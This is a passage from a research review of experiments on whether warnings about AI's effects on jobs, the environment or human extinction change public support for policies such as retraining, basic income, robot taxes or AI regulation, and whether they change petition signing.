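| Menon and Zhang | Concern about technological unemployment | Expected timing of job losses; support for basic income, limits on automation and retraining | Probably before people expected to lose their own jobs sooner |

The existing results suggest that a short warning rarely changes how people see their own job prospects, so these experiments don't test the insurance theory fairly. The strongest evidence against the theory would be if people came to believe they would lose their own jobs and still didn't want more protection, but none of the experiments clearly shows this.

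For a campaigner trying to build support for a safety net, it makes little difference whether the theory is wrong or the warning is too weak to trigger the effect the theory predicts.

The choice of policies may also matter. Of the three that Menon and Zhang's abstract names, only a basic income would replace lost wages, and it would go to everyone, including people who kept their jobs. Retraining helps people find new work, and limits on automation are meant to preserve existing jobs. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, is closer to what the theory describes. It was among the 79 economic policies in a survey that the advocacy group CSAIP published in August 2026, *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*. The group reported growing anxiety about job loss but no consensus on what to do about it.

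Money may not replace everything people fear losing, either. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most would leave their job if they were guaranteed their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120% of it. For that fifth, a basic income would be poor insurance against losing work they value for reasons other than pay. But this group is too small to explain why average support for a basic income didn't rise.

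### A new trial with no results yet

In June 2026 Nicolas Bottan and Marcel Preuss, two economists at Cornell University, registered an experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that could help distinguish between these explanations. They planned to survey 1,500 people between June 16 and June 27. The registry entry predates the data collection and contains no results.

The trial independently randomizes three parts of each person's survey, in a 3 × 2 × 2 design. First, each person watches one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive and better paid, and the control video covers the Coase theorem, an unrelated idea in economics. Second, for some people, the questions that follow begin with the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" Third, near the end, some people read that AI may increase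 the returns to owning businesses, software and data centers, which mostly belong to wealthier households.

That last message comes just before the questions on wealth inequality and taxes on capital. By then people have answered the questions on jobs, redistribution and AI regulation, so it can't affect those answers.

The trial measures people's expectations for themselves separately from their expectations for the labor market. It also measures support for general redistribution separately from support for AI regulation. If the video about replacing workers makes people more pessimistic about their own prospects but doesn't increase their support for redistribution, that would be much stronger evidence against the insurance theory than the earlier studies provide. If it makes them pessimistic only about the labor market, the result will look more like Ladreit's.

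People can also sign up for training during the survey, which shows whether they respond to the threat by protecting themselves. Someone who decides to learn new skills may feel less need for the government to step in.

Bottan and Preuss will test a public that has heard far more about AI and jobs than Menon and Zhang's respondents had. In an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 adults, Americans expected AI to expand the economy but not employment (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Many people in the control group may therefore already believe the video's message.

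### Do the job results carry over to catastrophe?

Menon and Zhang connect their results to a broader finding that making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it. The press release applies this lesson to public support for regulation. The experiment was about unemployment, so applying the lesson to regulation meant to prevent a catastrophe would be a stretch.

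The insurance theory doesn't apply to human extinction. Unemployment insurance moves money from people who keep their jobs to people who lose them. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect. A government could compensate the survivors of a smaller disaster, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, but most people would presumably much rather it prevented the attack. The failure of job warnings to raise support for a basic income is therefore weak evidence about whether extinction warnings raise support for a pause.

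Catastrophe warnings also avoid one of the problems that Ladreit found. A nurse can believe that AI will replace clerks and still feel secure, but anyone who accepts a warning of human extinction has to accept that it applies to them. This gives some reason to expect catastrophe warnings to affect policy views more than job warnings do. The Oxford experiment fits that expectation, since support for both a regulator and a pause rose, but it is only one small study. People may also find extinction too remote or strange to think about in personal terms.

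The closest equivalent to a pause in the job studies is a limit on automation, and the evidence on whether warnings raise support for one is mixed. Menon and Zhang found no increase. But Gallego and colleagues found that Spanish workers who were concerned about technology wanted to slow it down rather than receive compensation, and Wu (2022), in an American experiment that Ladreit reviews, found more demand to restrict companies' use of new technology. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that demand for strict rules on workplace AI in 11 countries also depended on what happened to jobs and profits in the scenario. Warnings may raise support for preventing a harm more easily than support for compensating its victims.

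The result about dates may be more relevant to warnings of catastrophe, since campaigners often stress that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that moving the date closer may add little to a warning's effect. It is uncertain whether this holds when the threat is extinction. Most people who read that AI would take their jobs in 2060 could expect to have retired by then, but many would expect their children to be alive, and extinction in that year would threaten them.

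## When does policy support change although perceived risk does not?

In a British experiment, people who used ChatGPT for a few work tasks became more supportive of government retraining programs, although they felt no more likely to lose their own jobs. Warnings about job losses tend to have the opposite effect, raising concern without changing policy views.

It is hard to show that policy support changed while perceived risk did not. Researchers have to ask about a belief that could plausibly affect policy support, and measure it precisely enough to show that it stayed the same. If they didn't ask about a belief, it may have changed undetected. Of four experiments that look like candidates, only the British one comes close to meeting these requirements.

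### Trying ChatGPT at work

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, but only 30% used ChatGPT weekly and 23% said they never used it. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it.

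The first task was to improve a rude, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute. The second was to judge two texts arguing for and against a universal basic income, and the third was to answer questions about a difficult passage. Everyone then answered the same questions about jobs, AI and government.

| Outcome | Without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to lose my job to AI, software or a robot within five years | 19% | −2.7 points (not significant) |
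| Likely to lose my job for lack of technological skills | 9% | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 points |
| Government should ensure training for all who want it (1–5) | 4.13 | +0.21 |
| Government should ensure a job for all who want one (1–5) | 3.82 | +0.14 (borderline) |
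| Government should ensure a reasonable living standard for the unemployed (1–5) | 4.03 | +0.13 (borderline) |
| Political position, from 0 (left) to 10 (right) | 4.56 | −0.33 |

Support for training rose by about 0.2 SD, a respectable increase for a survey that took most people about half an hour. Support for the other two social policies rose by roughly half as much, and those increases could more easily be due to chance.

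The null result on personal risk is fairly precise. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a rise of more than about two percentage points in the share who expected to lose their job to a machine, and more than about four points in the share who expected to lose it through a lack of skills. But the researchers collapsed a five-point scale into "likely" and everything else, so they would have missed someone moving from "very unlikely" to "unlikely."

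By contrast, people who used ChatGPT were less likely both to call AI a threat to humanity and to want the government to limit it. This fits the usual assumption that support for regulation depends on perceived risk, though spending a pleasant half hour with a useful product could have lowered each independently. The experiment is therefore evidence that support for retraining can rise without greater fear for one's own job, but not that support for restricting AI can rise without greater fear of AI.

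It also contrasts with the Georgia State experiment, in which an article about AI's benefits improved people's expectations of AI without reducing the importance they placed on regulation. Using AI may be more persuasive than reading about it. The questions also differed, and someone can want the government to regulate AI without wanting to limit its uses.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Haslberger and colleagues registered three predictions based on the theory that people at risk want insurance. They expected ChatGPT users to become more afraid of losing their jobs, more negative about AI, and more supportive of progressive social policy.

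The first prediction failed, and the results for the second were significant in the opposite direction. Only the prediction about social policy was correct. The researchers were apparently wrong about the process that would lead people to their policy views.

They then proposed another explanation, which they call sociotropic, meaning that it concerns society as a whole. People who tried ChatGPT may have expected to benefit from AI while realizing that others would lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Concern for those others could be partly self-interested. The researchers cite earlier work in which fear of crime made rich people in very unequal regions more supportive of redistribution.

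Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not preregister this explanation. This matters because an explanation written to fit the results will fit them whether or not it is true.

In the version published in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) make a narrower claim. In the abstract, they report stronger support only for "activating" social policy, which helps people train for or find work, and say that exposure to AI "may" prompt concern for others. This fits the results better, because training was the only one of the three policies with a clearly significant increase in support.

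### Were people thinking of others' losses?

The survey did not measure whether respondents expected other people to lose their jobs to AI. That expectation could have risen among ChatGPT users and increased their support for training. The experiment therefore shows policy support changing without a change in perceived risk only when the risk is to one's own job.

The best available clue comes from a final question, which asked people what they thought was most important in dealing with AI's effects on the labor market. After removing 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, the researchers used software to sort the rest by theme. ChatGPT users wrote slightly less about job losses and the need for retraining or income support, and slightly more about the limitations of current AI. The differences were small, at a little over one percentage point each, but they were the opposite of what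 the theory predicts, which is that people preoccupied with others' losses would write about them more.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT users may have thought large-scale help was less likely to be needed. The suggestion is reasonable, but it makes the users' greater support for such help harder to explain.

In the American job-loss experiments, concern about other people's jobs was evidently not enough to increase support for helping workers. Zhang convinced people that automation threatened American jobs, and Ladreit made people more anxious about them, but average support didn't rise in either case. Such concern might raise support only among people who are also optimistic about their own prospects, if those who expect to gain from AI feel they can afford to be generous.

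Optimism about AI could also weaken policy support. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preprint on Western Europe, argues that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to raise their earnings, so exposure is more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it.

Alternatively, ChatGPT may have changed people's views through what it wrote. Both groups read the texts about basic income, but only one had a chatbot to help assess them. If its answers tended to favor basic income, its users read more arguments for a generous welfare state than the other group did. This could also explain why they placed themselves further to the left, a surprising change after three short tasks. Haslberger and colleagues offer another possible reason for that shift. The question about political position came after the ones on social policy, so people who had just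 endorsed left-wing policies may have wanted to seem consistent. Repeating the experiment with apolitical texts would be an easy way to test the chatbot explanation.

### The average may hide people who did feel more at risk

Average perceived personal risk was flat, but some groups moved in opposite directions. Among people without a university degree, 6% of the control group expected to lose their job through a lack of skills, compared with 14% of ChatGPT users. Among graduates, the figures were 11% for the control group and 8% for ChatGPT users.

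Support for the two policies that most directly protect people from unemployment followed a similar pattern. ChatGPT raised support for a job guarantee by about 0.45 points among people without a degree and by almost nothing among graduates. For unemployment benefits, the increases were about 0.30 and 0.06 points. (The working paper's appendix prints the column headings for these policy results in reverse order, so readers who check the figures should allow for that.)

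The results also differed between men and women. Among women, 7% of those who used ChatGPT feared losing out for lack of skills, compared with 13% of the control group, and ChatGPT users' support for unemployment benefits was about 0.3 points lower. Among men, 10% of ChatGPT users had this fear, compared with 8% of the control group, and users' support was about 0.3 points higher.

We would expect patterns like these if people wanted insurance against their own risks, but they are weak evidence for that explanation. The sample included only 213 people without a degree, and that group became, if anything, less likely to expect to lose their jobs to a machine. With this many comparisons, some will fit the explanation by chance.

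Support for training rose by about 0.19 points among graduates, who became no more afraid on either question. The insurance theory can't easily explain this result, which is the experiment's clearest example of a policy view changing while the measured risk belief did not.

### Does a sense of fairness change policy views?

People might also support displaced workers because they think the workers have been treated unfairly, even if they feel safe themselves. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) measured views on fairness and policy among 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US.

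All participants read about a manufacturer introducing new technology. One group saw a news item that said only that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would accept lower wages. Another group read that some jobs would disappear, others would appear, and prices might fall. The largest group saw tables with specific figures for jobs, wages and prices.

People rated the fairness of the company's decision on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.23 among those who read only about the costs, 3.68 among those who read the vague description of costs and benefits, and 3.37 among those who saw figures. The 0.45-point difference between the first two groups is nearly half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a few sentences of text.

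Support for eight policies, including retraining, a basic income, a tax on automation and limits on immigration, barely differed between the groups. The largest difference between the costs-only and vague groups was 0.07 points, for a basic income, according to Magistro and colleagues' appendix. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.16 points to a rise of 0.03, so this is a fairly precise null result. A few differences within single countries were significant, such as lower support for social spending among Americans who read the vague description. But eight policies, four countries and two comparisons make 64 tests, and we would expect about three false positives among them.

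Policy support didn't change in this experiment, so it isn't an example of support changing while perceived risk stays the same. The researchers expected news of benefits to make automation seem less risky, but they didn't ask participants about risk, so we don't know whether it did. Because every group read about automation, the experiment also can't show whether reading about it at all affects policy views.

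Hearing about gains as well as losses did not raise support for spending on laid-off workers. This counts against one version of the explanation for the ChatGPT results, that people become generous once they see that technology will create enough wealth to compensate the losers. The evidence is limited, though, because the gains came from a single company.

Fairness may have made so little difference because the question was about the company. A person can think a firm is entitled to buy robots and still want the government to retrain the people it lays off. The ratings also depended heavily on how much consumers benefited. Halving the product's price raised perceived fairness by 0.33 points, about four times as much as saving 100 low-skilled jobs.

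Other evidence gives the fairness explanation some support. Magistro and colleagues describe a British experiment by Jeffrey (2021) in which a politically charged message made people more likely to think that inequality caused by automation would be unfair. This belief seemed to raise support for redistribution, but the message had no clear effect on support overall. In *Policy interventions for the future of work*, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025) found that Australians who worried about technology outpacing workers' skills were particularly likely to favor taxing technology companies. They interpret this as a demand that companies take responsibility for the disruption they cause. But they compared people who already held different views, so the worry may not have caused the support.

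### Messages about AI and the environment

A message can also change policy views by changing what people think AI is good for. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental harms, or nothing. The positive message said that AI could help cut energy use and emissions from buildings. The negative one said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

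All the answers below are on scales from −100 to 100, and the effects are differences from the group that read nothing.

| Outcome | Average with no message | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling | not reported | +15.4 | −6.3 |

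In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the relevant belief changed a lot. Support for regulation moved in the expected direction, but by only about a fifth as many points. The evidence for even that shift may be weaker than it appears, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had registered their predictions in advance, but under the usual two-sided test, the negative message's effect on support for regulation would narrowly miss significance. The positive message's effect wasn't significant even under the one-sided test.

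The group that read nothing thought, on average, that AI would be slightly good for the environment, but still favored stricter environmental rules for AI companies. Many of them may simply like the idea of environmental regulation.

The positive message raised support for subsidies and clearly shifted people's views on AI and the environment, but it didn't significantly change what they thought AI would do to their lives, their work or humanity. The relevant belief for an energy subsidy is whether AI saves energy. If the study had asked only the broader questions, policy views might have seemed to change without any change in beliefs about AI.

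### Having an algorithm for a boss

The last candidate is a field experiment that used real work instead of opinions about an imaginary company. In February 2023, researchers invited 2,375 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to do paid work and take three surveys, and 1,502 completed the final one. After the first survey, some workers learned that an algorithm had decided whether they would get a $3 task or a $1 task, while others learned that a member of staff had decided. The tasks had different names but were identical.

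Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort. Several days later, though, they were no more or less willing than other workers to let algorithms make government decisions, such as where to send police patrols or who should receive food stamps. Being turned down by an algorithm for the better-paid task didn't change their views either.

The job itself had more effect. Workers rated expert comments about either AI or fashion. Reading mostly positive comments about AI made workers more favorable to its use in government, including those who were skeptical at first. For example, support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction rose by 12 percentage points. Workers who read positive comments most often said they were persuaded by the ones about AI's accuracy and its potential to make workplaces safer.

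The study reported no measure of how dangerous workers thought AI was, so we can't tell whether the comments also reduced perceived risk. The policy question was also about letting the government use AI rather than regulating AI companies, and a person could easily support both.

Personal experience changed general views of AI in the ChatGPT experiment but not in this one. This may be because the British participants used AI as a tool and could see what it did for them, while the American workers only received its judgment and so learned little about what it could do for anyone else.

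### Which experiment is a true case?

| Experiment | Was a relevant risk belief measured? | Did it move? | Did policy views move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues, retraining | Own job: yes; other people's jobs: no | Own job: not on average | Yes |
| Haslberger and colleagues, limits on AI | Yes, threat to humanity | Fell | Fell |
| Magistro and colleagues | No | Unknown | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes, environmental impact | Yes, in both directions | Yes, but much less for regulation |
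| Algorithmic boss | No | Unknown | Not after the experience; yes after positive comments |

None of these experiments raised support for preventing an AI catastrophe while leaving fear of one unchanged. Even the hope article in the Oxford experiment raised perceived risk as well as support for a regulator, though by less than the frightening article did.

Even the result for retraining may not last. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT was new in mid-2023 and that people may feel more at risk as employers adopt AI more widely. If they do, self-interest could become a stronger reason to support retraining. Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, in *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, have begun to study how people weigh expert forecasts against their own experience with AI when they form views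 on social policy. Researchers would also need to ask people how many other workers they expect to lose their jobs to test whether concern for others explains the original result.

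## Which policies respond, and does support turn into action?

The apparent effect of a warning about AI can depend on what people are asked afterward. In a large experiment in three countries, people who read a gloomy political speech about AI and jobs became more likely to say that politicians should intervene and slightly more likely to favor a tax on robots. But they were no more likely to favor redistribution than people who had read a cheerful speech, and not measurably more willing to sign a petition than people who had read nothing.

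### A politician's speech about AI

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned 3,304 people to a control group and the rest to read one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons." In the optimistic speech, he or she predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and in the balanced speech, said that either outcome was possible.

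In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. Readers of the pessimistic speech were also 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when giving reasons for or against intervention.

Each speech followed its forecast with a promise of policies, however, and in the pessimistic speech the politician pledged to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, so the pledge was fresh in their minds when the survey asked whether politicians should act. A promise of government action can't be the whole explanation, because demand for intervention fell among readers of the optimistic speech, in which the politician promised policies to promote AI. But the experiment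 can't show how much of the 6.7 points came from the forecast and how much from the pledge.

The experiment also can't show whether the speech changed what people believed about AI and jobs in general, because Battiston and colleagues asked about that only beforehand. Afterward, they asked respondents how likely they were to lose their own jobs to AI or automation within five years. The answers didn't differ significantly between the groups, and people who had read a speech were, if anything, slightly more optimistic. If the pessimistic speech worked by making people more worried about jobs, they were probably worried about other people's jobs.

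The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, where the effect wasn't significant.

These effects seem to have been short-lived. When the team surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, demand for intervention no longer differed significantly between the groups. If those respondents were evenly split, a lasting effect of 6.7 points would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of showing up as significant, so it had probably faded, though an effect half that size could easily have gone undetected. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government happened between the two surveys, and may have made a three-paragraph speech harder to remember.

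### From "do something" to a particular policy

After the general question, respondents could choose any number of nine policies, which Battiston and colleagues sorted into five groups. The table shows the results for the 10,877 people, about 95% of the sample, who said they had paid full attention. The first three columns of figures show differences from the control group in percentage points, and the last shows the difference between the pessimistic and optimistic speeches.

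| Outcome | Pessimistic | Balanced | Optimistic | Pessimistic minus optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | +7.8 | +5.5 | −1.5 (not significant) | +9.3 |
| Tax firms that use robots | +2.4 | +0.5 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) | +4.0 |
| Regulate AI and social media; break up big technology companies | +2.5 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +0.1 |
| Redistribution (minimum wage, universal income, unemployment benefits, lower taxes on labor) | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
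| Education and workplace training | +3.3 | +5.1 | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| Tax credits and subsidies for innovation | +0.4 (not significant) | +3.9 | +3.8 | −3.4 |

Judging by the standard errors, the figures for regulation and redistribution are average changes across the policies in each group.

The pessimistic and optimistic speeches both appeared to raise support for nearly every policy, and they raised support for redistribution by the same amount. It is hard to see why a promise of growth and new jobs would make people want higher unemployment benefits as much as a warning of job losses does.

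Perhaps reading any political speech about AI gets people thinking about policy. Another possible explanation is that some people quit the survey when they reached the questions about the speech, which the control group didn't have to answer. Those who quit were more likely to be young, less educated and on low incomes. Those who stayed may also have been more patient, and patient people may tick more boxes on a list of nine policies. Battiston and colleagues' main results held up when they adjusted for differences in age, gender, education, income and employment, but they couldn't adjust for patience.

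Comparing the speeches with each other largely avoids this problem, since readers of all three faced the same hurdle and the groups that remained were similar. The pessimistic speech looks much less powerful in this comparison. It raised general demand for action by about nine points more than the optimistic speech did, and support for a robot tax by four points more. Support for redistribution did not differ between the two, and the standard errors imply that any true difference was probably smaller than two points. The result for regulation of technology companies was almost the same as for redistribution.

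This comparison also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. According to the results section, all three speeches raised support for redistribution, but according to the discussion, messages about the harm from AI don't increase support for policies protecting workers. The first statement is true when the speeches are compared with the control group, and the second fits when they are compared with each other.

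The null result for regulation is weak evidence about the effect of warnings of catastrophe, because the regulation item was about privacy and data collection. None of the nine policies was a pause, a safety regulator or a limit on dangerous AI systems.

### Slow the technology or compensate the workers?

The robot tax is the only one of the nine policies that directly makes it more expensive to replace a worker with a machine. Other studies also suggest that people who feel threatened by technology may prefer holding it back to receiving help after it arrives, as Gallego and colleagues found among Spanish workers.

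Anelli, Colantone and colleagues made the threat more personal in a 2025 experiment, *What If You See It?* They showed workers videos of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, performing the core task that people in their occupation do most often. According to a summary by Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

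This is a fairer test of the insurance theory than the earlier experiments on job loss, because an accountant who has watched a chatbot do the accounts can't easily assume that AI threatens only other people's jobs. But the result counts against the theory only if the videos convinced workers that their own jobs were in danger. They may have been impressed by the software and still thought their jobs were safe.

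These studies make it plausible that warnings about jobs raise support for restrictions more than support for compensation, but the pattern isn't reliable enough to plan a campaign around. Menon and Zhang's forecasts of job losses didn't raise support even for limits on automation. In Battiston and colleagues' full sample, the pessimistic speech raised support for a robot tax by about 3.5 points in both the United States and Italy, though both estimates were borderline significant. Support in Germany fell slightly.

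A robot tax is also an ambiguous example of a restriction. One person might support it to discourage companies from buying robots. Another might be happy for companies to buy as many as they like, as long as the tax makes them share the gains, which is closer to redistribution.

### Promising to sign and signing

Supporting a policy in a survey takes little effort, so Battiston and colleagues tested whether people would do a little more by offering respondents a choice of three Change.org petitions. One called for protecting workers from technological change, one for promoting the technology, and one for balancing the two.

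Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only 320 people did, about 3% of respondents and roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. The others may still have been sincere. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, some time after people had chosen a petition, and it took them to another website where they had to sign publicly.

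The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, but it raised willingness to sign any petition by only 0.8 points (95% confidence interval about −1.7 to 3.3). The speech may have had a small effect on willingness to sign, but almost certainly a smaller one than it had on demand for intervention.

The balanced speech lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points and the optimistic speech by 3.0. Battiston and colleagues conclude in their title that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential," but this applies only to those two speeches, because the warning didn't measurably reduce willingness to sign. They also couldn't link the 320 real signatures to the speeches people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether any speech affected actual signing.

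The pessimistic speech made people over 65 7.7 points more willing to sign the petition to protect workers, compared with 0.9 points in the whole sample. This is one subgroup among a dozen, so the result could be due to chance, but it remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of estimates in the analysis. The insurance theory doesn't easily explain it, since most people over 65 have no job to lose to AI. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren, or they may take petitions more seriously.

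Battiston and colleagues calculate that their 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures across the whole American population. This estimate assumes that every American, like the participants, would see the petition at the end of a survey about AI that they had been paid to take.

### Is extinction the least motivating message?

A British trial compared warnings about extinction with warnings about other harms, and appears to have found that they did the least to motivate people. The trial was by Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest and social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, describes the results. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index that went up to 100, the scores included:

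| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The extinction message scored 14 out of 100, but the post doesn't explain how the Lab calculated the index. The score doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that the warning had no effect. The perfect score for environmental damage suggests that the Lab gave the most motivating harm 100 and scaled the others to match. The meaning of 14 then depends on what zero stands for. If zero is the willingness of people who read no warning, the extinction message had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one. If zero is something else, such as the lowest score on one part of the index, the extinction message could have worked nearly as well as the others.

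Reading about extinction could rank last among the harms and still make people more likely to sign a petition. For example, if 20% of people would sign without reading anything, 30% after reading about environmental damage, and 27% after reading about extinction, then extinction would rank last but still raise signing by seven percentage points. The post doesn't give the raw results for each harm or for a control group, which we would need to check whether this happened.

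More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This shows that many people will act when asked, but not that the warnings persuaded them. The same post reports that 89% of people in Britain want an independent AI regulator, so many participants may have been ready to sign before reading the warnings.

The differences between harms may also be less certain than they appear from the scores. The Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, described experiments with eight conditions. If the final trial also had eight equal groups, each contained about 430 people. A gap of five percentage points in petition signing between two harms could then easily be due to chance, although an index could make it look large.

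According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The study didn't randomly assign anger, so people who already cared about AI may just have been both angrier and more willing to act. In the Oxford experiment, fear predicted support for a regulator. Support might depend more on fear and action more on anger, but the two studies used different messages and questions.

The post isn't always a reliable guide to its sources. It says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same survey report as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60%. The post also contrasts a London protest about extinction that drew 300 people with a petition against a Pennsylvania data center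 that drew more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march, so the comparison is weak evidence of which cause motivates people more.

Extinction also ranked last in Trippenbach and colleagues' own test on 1,063 Americans, though that test too only ranked the messages against each other. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its score a lot. Mental health ranked poorly mainly because of a single message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme would have scored about zero. Extinction's weakness seems to have been broader, since it ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. The exception was people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

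Messages about jobs ranked highest overall, but focus groups give a reason to doubt that these messages would lead people to protest. Trippenbach and colleagues report that participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This could help explain why warnings about job loss raise concern without raising support for policy.

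The test's designers had a stake in the result. They were writing to recommend a strategy for building public pressure, and had already given psychological reasons to expect messages about extinction to fail. But they take extinction risk seriously and had no obvious wish to play it down. Social Change Lab also promised in its proposal to produce findings that AI safety campaigners could use, but it didn't commit to a particular message.

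The two rankings agree about extinction, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke. They are weaker evidence about what should replace it, because environmental damage, the most motivating harm in the Lab's ranking, wasn't one of the six themes in the American test. Neither result contradicts the Oxford experiment, in which articles about catastrophe raised support for a regulator and a pause compared with no article, since a message can raise support even if others work better.

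People may also be poor judges of what would motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a 2026 study in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages about climate change. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them act, but didn't check whether anyone acted.

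### Can a message produce action without changing minds?

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, report two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The petitions covered ten causes, including nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs and child poverty. None was about the dangers of AI in general, though one opposed facial recognition. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

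The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways for a chatbot to persuade people. In one, the chatbot gave people facts and evidence about the issue. In another, it helped them plan when and how to act. In a third, it could combine all the techniques.

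| Result in the second experiment | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition's cause | +0.02 SD | +0.25 SD |
| Signing the petition | +16.2 points | +23.7 points |

Facts about the issue were among the best ways to raise support, but they raised signing the least. The combined approach raised signing the most, followed by making a plan, at 21.2 points. Some approaches didn't significantly change support, yet every one raised signing by at least 16 points, so people can evidently take a small political action without first becoming more convinced of the cause.

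Across the eight approaches, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to behavior.

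The warning is sensible, but these correlations are very imprecise. With only eight approaches, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The approaches also differed so little in their effect on signing that chance alone could have changed their ranking. The experiments therefore show only that the most persuasive approach on one measure needn't be the most persuasive on the other, not that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

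The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but they increased signing mainly among people who did. Someone who already supports a cause may have little room to become more supportive, but may never have signed anything for it.

This may be good news for AI campaigns, since most Americans already favor a regulator. They might get more signatures by asking those people to act than by making them more afraid. An article about how AI could cause a catastrophe resembles the fact-based approach in these experiments, which was good at changing minds but worst at getting signatures.

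But unlike a chatbot, an article can't respond to a reader's answers or hesitation, or ask the reader directly to sign. The participants were also paid to talk to the chatbot, while the control group was invited to sign the petition without hearing any arguments for it. Some of the increase may have come from discussing the petition and being asked directly to sign. Battiston and colleagues gave their respondents less encouragement to sign and a less convenient link, and hardly any signed. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for AI risk, which would give some people a warning to read, some a direct request to act, and some both, then count real signatures in each group.

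## How large a policy shift should a change in risk belief produce?

Several experiments found no detectable change in policy support after a warning about AI, but we should have expected only a small one. A short article usually changes risk beliefs only a little, and a small change in belief should produce an even smaller change in policy views. Many of the experiments had too few participants to detect a change that small.

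### How closely belief and support go together

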